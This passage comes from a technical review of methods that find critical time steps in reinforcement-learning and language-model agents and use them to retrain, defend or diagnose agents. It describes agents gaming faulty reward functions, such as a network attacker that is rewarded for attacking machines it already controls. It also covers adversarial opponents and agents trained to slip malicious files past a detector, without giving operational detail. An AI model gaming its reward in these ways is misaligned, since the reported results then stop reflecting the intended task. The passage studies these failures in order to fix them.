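In their own repair, Cheng and colleagues retrain the policy network. They find the stretch of each recorded episode that StateMask ranks highest, replay the game up to the start of that stretch, and let the agent train from there to the end. The agent practises the decisive stretch far more often than if every game started from the beginning. What it learns can also carry over to similar states, which a look-up table would not cover.

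Restarting from the steps StateMask ranked highest raised the win rate by 0.5 points in DouDizhu, 1.9 in Pong, and 2.4 in both Connect 4 and You-Shall-Not-Pass. StateMask's ranking did best in all four games, but EDGE's still gained 2.0 points in Connect 4, so the exact choice of step mattered little there.

These gains are so small that how they were measured matters. If each win rate comes from 500 games, as in the paper's other repair tests, a gain of 0.5 percentage points is two or three extra wins. The standard deviation over three repeats in Pong was 0.12 points, less than one game in 500, whereas independent sets of 500 games would typically differ by one or two points. So the repeats may have reused the same random numbers. This would make the comparison before and after the repair more precise, but would not show whether the gain holds in games with different random numbers.

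Yu and colleagues report a larger improvement from retraining a driving agent on the steps that AIRS ranked highest. In 500 test drives, the share that reached the destination without a collision rose from 80 to 100 per cent. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues compared their results with an agent that trained for longer in the ordinary way, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

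### Too much practice in one place

Restarting only from critical states can make an agent worse. In the RICE paper, Cheng and colleagues applied StateMask's repair to eight agents. Six improved, but the driving agent's score fell from 10.30 to 7.62, and the score of an agent defending a computer network fell from −23.64 to −26.98.

They attribute this to overfitting, which they examined in a security test where an agent alters malicious files to get them past a detector. The table shows how often the agent succeeded, by retraining method and by where its test episodes started.

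| Retraining | Start of test episodes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 33.8 |
| Further ordinary training | Ordinary | 38.8 |
| From critical states only | Critical states | 50.8 |
| From critical states only | Ordinary | 36.2 |
| From a mixture of starts | Ordinary | 58.4 |
| From a mixture, with a bonus for novelty | Ordinary | 68.2 |

An agent that always starts in critical states gets no practice at reaching them. Training for these states can also change what it does earlier in an episode, because one network controls its behaviour everywhere. The fall from 50.8 to 36.2 per cent fits this explanation. However, Cheng and colleagues don't report how the original agent did when it started in the critical states, so part of the 50.8 per cent may be due to an easier starting point. The comparison from ordinary starts is more reliable, and it shows that the retrained agent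 did slightly worse than one that had trained for longer.

### Mixing the starts

RICE's remedy is to vary the starting states and to encourage the agent to try new things. Each round of retraining works like this:

1. With probability p, the original agent plays an episode, the mask network picks out the most critical state in it, and the simulator returns to that state. Otherwise, the round starts from an ordinary starting state.
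2. The agent plays on from there.
3. At each step, it receives the task's reward plus a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state.
4. PPO updates the policy.

The bonus comes from a technique called random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and another learns to predict its output. The bonus at each step is

λ ‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖²

where f is the fixed network, f̂ is the predictor, s is the state the agent has just reached and λ sets the size of the bonus. Predictions are poor in states the agent has rarely seen and improve as it returns to them, so the bonus fades. Without it, an agent that has settled into a mediocre habit might just repeat the habit from its new starting point. Performance improved whenever λ was above zero, and the exact value made little difference.

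This method raised the driving agent's score from 10.30 to 17.03. In one of its failed drives, the agent cut across two lanes and hit another car. The mask network marked the lane change as the critical moment, and after retraining the agent took another path and avoided the collision.

### Why a quarter or a half?

Cheng and colleagues tried setting p to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The agents did poorly at 0, where every round has an ordinary start, and at 1, where every round starts in a critical state. A value of 0.25 or 0.5 usually worked best.

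The theory behind RICE contains a possible explanation, although the final formula hides it. Let V* be the expected return of the best possible policy from an ordinary start, and V′ that of the retrained policy. One step of the proof shows that

V* − V′ ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max_s [d*(s) / μ(s)]

Here ε limits how much the retrained policy could still gain from a single better action, averaged over the states it meets in training. d*(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ(s) is the probability that a round of training starts there:

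μ(s) = β d̂(s) + (1 − β) ρ(s)

where d̂ is the distribution of critical states, ρ is the distribution of ordinary starting states, and β is the share of critical starts, which p controls. The bound is large if the best policy spends much of its time in states where training rarely starts.

Suppose a task has an early part and a late part, each treated as a single state, and the best policy spends three quarters of its time in the early part. Ordinary starts are all early and critical states are all late. If β is the share of critical starts, the largest ratio is the greater of 0.75/(1 − β) and 0.25/β. It is 1 when β is 0.25, 1.5 when β is 0.5 and 3 when β is 0.75. It is infinite when β is 0 or 1, because training then never starts in one of the two parts. A mixture is therefore best in this example, and the ideal share of critical starts equals the share of time the best policy spends in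 the late part.

Cheng and colleagues derive their final bound by dropping the ordinary starts from μ. The bound is proportional to 1/β, which they treat as a constant. Taken literally, it implies that training should start only from critical states (β = 1), but this was one of the worst settings in practice.

The argument also depends on strong assumptions, including that the original agent already visits every state the best policy visits. Cheng and colleagues give a case where this fails, Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Their agent had barely left its starting point after a million training steps, so its episodes contained no state worth returning to, and RICE did no better than the novelty bonus alone.

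Another assumption is that a policy with a higher return always covers the best policy's states better, in the sense that the largest ratio is smaller. The paper supports this with an example with only two states. In a larger task, a policy could earn more overall while visiting one essential state less often.

Cheng and colleagues' final argument, that choosing states by importance amounts to sampling the states a better policy would visit, is doubtful. Reweighting an agent's experience implies a different policy only if some actions get more weight than others in the same state. The mask network receives only the state, so it gives every action in that state the same weight, and the implied policy is the original one. They say that the network takes the action into account implicitly, but they don't show how this would favour better actions. The case for starting in critical states rather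 than random ones therefore rests on the experiments.

### How much does the ranking contribute?

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also ran RICE with randomly chosen states from the agent's episodes in place of critical ones. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two versions as a fraction of the total improvement over the original agent.

| Task | Original agent | Further ordinary training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states | Gain due to the ranking |
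|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 14% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 6% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 6% |
| Blockchain mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 | 67% |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 | Over 100% |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 79% |
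| Evading a detector (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 58% |

In the four tasks with simulated robots, the ranking accounts for little of the improvement. In Hopper, the two versions of RICE are 15 points apart, with standard deviations of 39 and 21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A hopping or running robot repeats nearly the same movement throughout an episode, so one starting point is probably about as useful as another.

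The ranking matters much more in the other four tasks. In driving, critical states led to a score of 17.03 and random ones to 11.72, with standard deviations below 2. In network defence, critical states improved the agent, while random ones made it worse. The result for evading a detector is less certain because the standard deviations were about 8 points.

RICE with restarts from random states did about as well as further ordinary training in most tasks, and somewhat worse in driving and network defence. So restarts and a novelty bonus seem to add little unless the agent restarts in the right places. But those places might be simpler to find than the table suggests. If the critical states in driving tend to come early in an episode, restarting at any early moment might work equally well.

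The developer can also use StateMask's ranking instead of RICE's. The driving agent reached 16.28 with StateMask's, close to the 17.03 it reached with RICE's. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids training a mask by asking a language model to pick critical states from recorded episodes and give a reason for each. This saves computation, but a language model may miss states that matter only for one flawed policy, as happened in the key-and-door experiment.

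Even an accurate ranking can waste training time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state, so returning there teaches it little. They suggest skipping states where the policy has stopped changing or its value estimates are already accurate. RICE's mask may also rank a bad mistake as unimportant, but restarting just before or after the mistake could still help because the agent then practises the steps around it.

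### When the reward is at fault

Sometimes an agent's reward function encourages the unwanted behavior, and retraining the agent with the same rewards is then unlikely to fix it. Yu and colleagues found such a case in CyberBattleSim. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes this simulator as a network of computers with planted vulnerabilities, where an attacking agent that has already broken in tries to take over more of the network.

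Yu and colleagues started from the step that AIRS had marked in the episode where the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. They then examined the reward function and found two errors. Actions carried no time penalty, and attacks between machines the agent already owned could earn a reward.

Yu and colleagues trained new agents with corrected rewards. Adding a time cost raised the success rate from 89.3 to 99.3 per cent in a network arranged as a chain, and from 80.5 to 92.1 per cent in a randomly arranged one. Removing the reward for attacking owned machines raised the success rate to 99.6 per cent in the chain but lowered it slightly to 78.5 per cent in the random network. They suggest that rewards had become too rare there for the agent to learn well. With both corrections, the rates were 99.7 and 92.5 per cent, so the time cost accounted for most of the benefit. Microsoft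 acknowledged the reports and labelled them enhancements.

AIRS pointed to a suspicious step, but people had to work out what was wrong. Someone watching a recording might also have wondered why the agent kept attacking its own machines, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

The ranking contributed more clearly to a similar discovery by Cheng and colleagues. In the detector task, an agent repeated the same action several times and received a similar reward each time, yet the mask network rated only the first repetition as important. The reward function compared each new state with the start of the episode instead of with the previous step, so useless repetitions kept earning rewards. Most intermediate rewards were also close to zero, which made learning difficult. Training an agent with corrected rewards raised the success rate from 42.2 to 72.0 per cent. RICE had reached only 57.5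 per cent with the faulty rewards, so fixing the reward was more effective than repairing the agent.

### Hiding the opponent

Guo and colleagues also used EDGE to defend the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass against the blocker that falls over on purpose. EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps in which the blocker fell in a game that the runner lost, but gave much less weight to similar falls in a game that the runner won. Guo and colleagues concluded that the sight of the falling blocker was distracting the runner, so they hid the blocker from its view at the critical steps.

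The runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points. Hiding the blocker at steps chosen using four other rankings raised it by 9 to 25 points, so the timing seems to matter more here than it did for the look-up tables. This defence is also easier to explain than most patches, because it removes the information that causes the mistake.

The main results don't include a runner that never sees the blocker, or one that loses sight of it at random moments. If permanent blindness worked just as well against this opponent, the ranking would be unnecessary. The runner presumably needs to see an ordinary blocker to dodge it, so a complete test would also measure how the defence affects games against ordinary opponents. An opponent that kept training against the defended runner might learn to fall at other moments.

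In their main experiments, EDGE, StateMask, AIRS and RICE don't attack an agent again after repairing it. EDGE and StateMask report both attacks and repairs, but test them separately. The higher win rates after repair therefore don't show that the repaired agents are harder to attack.

There is some reason to doubt that an agent can be repaired at its critical states. Retraining from a critical state teaches the agent to choose well there, which doesn't help if an attacker overrides the choice. To withstand such an attack, the agent would have to practise recovering from bad actions, for instance by starting training episodes after a few random moves. Retraining can also change which states are critical, so a fair test would rank the repaired agent's states again and attack it at the new critical ones.

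### Checking the decisions that matter most

Most of these repairs rely on rankings that show where a decision matters, but not whether the agent gets it right. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, combine a ranking with a check of the agent's actual decisions. Their aim is to find every state from which the agent is not safe enough. They need a model of the environment that gives the probability of each possible next state after every action, and an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. The test proceeds in rounds:

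1. For every state, the algorithm computes the highest and lowest probability of staying safe among all policies that agree with the decisions checked so far.
2. If the lowest probability meets the required level, the state is safe, because even the worst decisions elsewhere can't change that. If the highest probability falls short, the state is unsafe.
3. The algorithm ranks states by how much the choice of action matters for safety, looks up what the agent does in the top-ranked ones and removes the alternatives from the model.
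4. The rounds continue until the two probabilities are almost equal in every state.

The ranking formula is

rank(s) = max_a e(s, a) − min_a e(s, a)

where e(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe that is still possible after action a. It has the same form as the value gap in HIGHLIGHTS, except that e assumes the safest later behaviour that the checked decisions still allow instead of the agent's own policy.

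When a checked decision turns out to be dangerous, the states leading up to it rise in the next ranking, because the agent can stay safe only by avoiding that situation. The test therefore works backwards from an accident to earlier decisions that could have prevented it.

Pranger and colleagues tried this on an agent that had to cross a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava. They classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, after looking up only 33 decisions. When they checked decisions in random order, they had to look up almost all of them. This agent had always started training from the same place. Another agent, trained from random starting places, was safe in every state where safety was possible. The comparison covers only one agent of each kind, but it fits RICE's finding that agents benefit from varied starting states.

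The method also distinguishes an agent's mistakes from hopeless situations. In a simulation with 25,517 states, a drone had to reach its goal in the wind with at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding buildings and staying within the boundaries. The control policies for the two highest wind settings were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where safe flight was possible. A developer could restart training from those states and ignore the ones where no action would help, although Pranger and colleagues don't try this.

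In the Atari skiing game, which has about 2.2 million states, checking every important decision took much longer. Pranger and colleagues therefore grouped similar states, tested a fifth of each group and marked the whole group as unsafe if any test failed. This required up to five times fewer tests but lost the guarantee, because a group in which every test succeeded can still contain an untested state where the agent crashes.

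## Do the methods carry over to agents built on language models?

The basic idea carries over, but researchers have had to replace the random action. An agent built on a language model works on a task over many turns. At each turn it writes a message or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that edits files, and then receives the result. Its state is the whole text of the run so far, and its action is the next message or tool call. An action drawn uniformly at random from all possible texts would be gibberish and would do harm at almost any step, so testing with it would show little about which steps matter.

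Most recent work instead compares the agent's action with other actions the same agent might have taken. This keeps the comparison realistic, but if the agent makes the same mistake every time, the alternatives contain it too, and the step looks unimportant.

Two other methods are hard to transfer. Pouget and colleagues' counting method works only if states recur, and long text histories rarely repeat word for word. Computing value gaps requires action values, which many of these agents never learn. GRPO, a common way to train them, compares each run's final reward with the average over several runs of the same task and gives every action in a run the same credit.

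### Branching at uncertain decisions

*CARL*, first posted in December 2025, changes GRPO so that agents that answer questions by searching for information learn mainly from their critical states. The criticality of a state is the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent's action there is sampled again and the agent then takes its most likely action at every later step. Measuring this takes many runs, so CARL estimates the entropy of the agent's actions instead. It samples several actions and averages how improbable each one was. Training then works like this:

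1. The agent completes one or more full runs of a task.
2. For each state in these runs, the algorithm divides the number of actions already tried there by the entropy, and picks the state with the lowest result.
3. The agent tries another action in that state and continues to the end. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out.
4. The value of a state is the average value of the branches that start from it. The credit for an action is the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the state in which the agent took it.
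5. The policy trains only on actions from states where the agent tried at least two.

For example, if one of two branches earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the state where they split has a value of 0.5, and the two actions get credits of +0.5 and −0.5.

With a model of 4 billion parameters and up to 32 actions per run, CARL averaged 59.2 out of 100 on seven sets of questions, against 57.4 for GRPO. CARL trained on 72 per cent fewer actions than GRPO, although its agent took about 23 per cent more actions to produce the runs.

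With up to 10 actions per run, CARL scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0. When CARL branched at random states instead of states chosen by entropy, it scored 56.2, worse than GRPO, which is good evidence that entropy finds useful places to branch. But when CARL used the reward of the whole run instead of credit for single actions, its score fell to 52.9, so the way it calculates credit mattered more than its choice of states.

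Entropy is still only a rough guide to criticality. Critical states tended to have higher entropy than uncritical ones, but the difference was moderate (a Cliff's delta of 0.42). If one state of each kind were picked at random, the critical one would have the higher entropy about 71 per cent of the time. An agent can be undecided between two search queries that return the same page, so entropy can be high when the choice has no consequences. CARL also averages entropy over the words in an action, so a 20-word query with only one uncertain word gets a low entropy even if that word decides the result.

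### High entropy or low entropy?

CARL treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state, whereas Huang and colleagues used low entropy in 2018. Both can be right because they apply to different stages of training. Huang and colleagues examined finished policies trained with an entropy bonus. In those policies, low entropy marks decisions that matter and that training has settled. CARL is used during training to find decisions that are still unsettled, where the agent can learn from trying another action.

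Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and training gradually makes the right one more likely.

| Probability of the right action | Entropy | CARL's criticality | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The value gap in the last column stays the same as the agent learns, because a wrong action always does the same harm. But CARL's criticality falls, so training moves on to other states. This suits training, but the measure is a poor choice for supervising or attacking the finished agent, because a state the agent has mastered ranks low even if an error there would be ruinous. The studies of language model agents described here use their rankings for training and diagnosis, and none uses them to time an attack.

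Entropy is low whether an agent is reliably right or reliably wrong. If the right action had a probability of 0.01, the entropy would again be 0.06 and CARL's criticality 0.10. CARL would therefore rarely branch where the agent has settled on a mistake, which is where a developer would most like to change its behaviour.

### Advice after the event

A second language model can help find settled mistakes. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models*, from February 2026, this model reads what happened after a given state and writes advice for that state, such as to pick up the green key before heading for the grey box. The advice goes into the agent's prompt, and the method compares the agent's action probabilities with and without it. The credit for an action a in state s is

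A(s, a) = β [log π′(a|s) − log π(a|s) + log Z(s)]

where π is the agent's policy without the advice and π′ its policy with it. β sets the scale, and Z(s) is the same for every action in the state. Actions that the advice makes more likely get more credit. The method averages these credits over several runs.

The total change in the probabilities, measured by KL divergence, shows how critical the state is. If advice raises the probability of the better of two actions from 0.3 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.79. If it raises it from 0.95 to 0.99, the divergence is only 0.02. A state that the agent already handles well therefore scores low, even if a lot depends on it. In the lost Pong rally, the score should be high for the wrong move against the steep ball and low for the early save, which is what a developer looking for faults would want.

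In the key-and-door corridor, the new score peaked at the key and at the state where the imperfect agent should have set off towards it. The language model had failed to identify this second state when naming critical states directly. The score probably picked it up because it is computed from the agent's own probabilities, so it doesn't depend on that model identifying this particular agent's mistakes.

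The method also needed only about 10 runs to estimate the credits as accurately as averaging the results of about 1,000 runs. However, a language model's training data covers what keys and doors are for, so the method would probably reduce the number of runs by less in a task unlike anything in that data.

The paper proves only that, for any two policies, some reward function exists for which the change in probabilities gives the correct credits. That function may differ from the task's own reward function. If the advice is bad, the formula still produces credits, but for a different goal.

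The case for the method therefore rests on its results. On four tasks in a small grid world, an agent trained with these credits did about as well as one trained with PPO on a similar-sized model, using roughly a tenth as many steps. Training still worked with hand-written advice that was only 70 per cent correct. But the method has to compute a probability for every possible action, which is easy with six moves but impossible with free text. The researchers suggest sampling actions instead but leave this for later work.

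### Which turn is worth training?

*Critical-State RL*, from September 2026, covers agents that call tools. It starts from the problem that a reward can vary for reasons unrelated to the current action. Suppose two tool calls both lead to success half the time. At the first, one version of the call always succeeds and another always fails. At the second, every version succeeds half the time because of what happens later. The rewards vary equally in both cases, but only the first call is worth training. The total variance has two parts:

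Var(z) = Var_a[Q(a)] + E_a[Var(z|a)]

Here z is a reward available within a few turns, and Q(a) is its average after action a in a fixed context. The first part comes from the choice of action and the second from later events. In the example, the action variance is 0.25 for the first call and zero for the second.

The researchers estimated the action variance in the main experiment by sampling eight actions in each context and running four continuations from each action. They then subtracted the variation between the action averages expected by chance. They prove that the largest gain from a small policy change is about √(2εV), where ε is the size of the change, measured by KL divergence, and V is the action variance.

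Karino and colleagues had already used the variance of expected returns to define critical states in 2020, but gave every action equal weight. *Critical-State RL* weights actions by how likely the agent is to take them, as CARL's criticality does. Its definition of a critical state has three conditions:

- The early reward captures everything the action contributes to final success.
- Some action would do better than the reference policy.
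- The agent's own likely actions differ in their average reward.

The third condition excludes a state where the agent always makes the same mistake, even though that state may be why the agent fails. The exclusion is reasonable for a method that learns by trial and error, because an agent that never tries the better action can't learn from it.

The researchers tested the method on two kinds of task in a tool-use benchmark. In one, a tool the agent needs becomes available only at a later turn. In the other, the user supplies a necessary detail late. The agent should wait at the turn before the missing item arrives and make the tool call at the turn after. The researchers trained a separate copy of a Gemma model on each of these turns.

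| Missing item | Turn trained | Action variance | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrives | 0.0267 | 14.0 | 28.3 |
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Detail | Before it arrives | 0.0361 | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| Detail | After it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

In both tasks, training helped more at the turn with the higher action variance. The result for the missing tool is fairly convincing, because the gain was similar across four training runs and most of it remained when the message announcing the tool used new wording. For the missing detail, the two turns differ by only 2.8 points, or about six of the 200 test tasks. Two comparisons are also too few to show how reliable the method is in general.

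The best turn to train on can vary between models. When the researchers trained a larger model, Nemotron, on the turn before the missing tool arrived, its accuracy rose by 4.4 points. A list of critical turns made for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

### Naming the decisive error

A developer with a failed run usually has to find its critical time step from the transcript alone. The 2025 Who&When benchmark tests whether language models can do this. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, annotators marked the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. The runs average 9 steps for automatically generated teams and 29 for hand-built ones.

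Early scores were low, at 25.5 per cent for the shorter runs and 8.8 per cent for the longer ones, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). By June 2026, *FALAT* (2026) had reached 46.0 and 29.1 per cent with a search guided by the dependencies between steps.

Newer models come close to or exceed those figures with a simple prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the marked step in 52.4 per cent of the shorter runs and Opus 4.8 in 39.3 per cent of the longer ones. These percentages match 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, samples too small for minor differences between models to mean much.

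*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored 52.7 per cent on all 184 runs. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Using its diagnoses to improve an agent's written instructions raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 points more than using the usual feedback did. Diagnoses can evidently be useful even if they often miss the exact step.

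The same method scored 80.3 per cent on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, where simple prompts already reached about 70 per cent. Its makers replayed successful runs up to a point, then inserted an error, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with known errors. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found an extreme case in runs of an agent called ALFAgent. The written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these labels were almost perfect, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error.

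A method can also guess the marked step from its position alone. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, which come mostly from simulated customer service, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Many of these agents had given up, and the labels put the failure at that point by convention. A replay could identify an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures. An agent that stops while success is still possible may not have made a single decisive error.

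This complicates another result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, and it found the marked step in 47.6 per cent of the shorter runs. Prompting the same model achieved 14.3 per cent at best. They conclude that the model has information about the error that is missing from its answer. They may be right, but the classifier was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model was not, so the classifier could also have learned where in a run the marked step tends to be.

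### Measuring when a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such labels by restarting the agent. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent and rebuilt the exact state of its files at many points in each run. They had the agent continue several times from each point and used the share of successes as its chance of solving the task from there. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in this chance. The drops add up to the agent's original chance of success, much as RUDDER's credits add up to the return, but the drops come from actual runs instead of a trained predictor.

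Four frontier models then read the transcripts and named the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66 per cent of the steps they named. Three of the models agreed on the exact step in only 3 of 57 transcripts, and the two newest also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator avoided that error, but the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels either.

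Zhang found similarly weak agreement in simulated household chores, where a language model's scores for the steps of a run had a median correlation of 0.11 with the effects measured by replay.

These results don't show that most of the named steps were correct actions. Shen and colleagues compare each action with what the same agent would do on average, while a reader probably compares it with what a competent programmer would do. Suppose the agent misreads a file in three out of four runs, and that it succeeds whenever it reads the file correctly and fails otherwise. Its chance of success before it opens the file is 0.25, so a misreading lowers that chance by only 0.25, although a correct reading would have raised it to 1.

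The measurements are also noisy. With 16 restarts before and after a named step, they would often miss a true drop of 0.1. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people with different strategies in mind can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure.

However, the measured chance of success is a better guide than a model's judgment for deciding where to restart a failing agent. The expected success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.57 when the task was restarted once a fresh attempt was more likely to succeed than the current one. It fell by 0.03 to 0.08 when the agent was restarted at the step a model had named.

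The obstacle is the amount of computation, because each failed run took 331 continuations on average. The agent had already solved each of these tasks at least twice in eight ordinary attempts, so a developer who only wanted a solution could have tried again. Replay makes more sense as a source of training data for a method that needs less computation. *AgenTracer* uses replayed and deliberately damaged runs to train a model of 8 billion parameters to find errors from the transcript alone.
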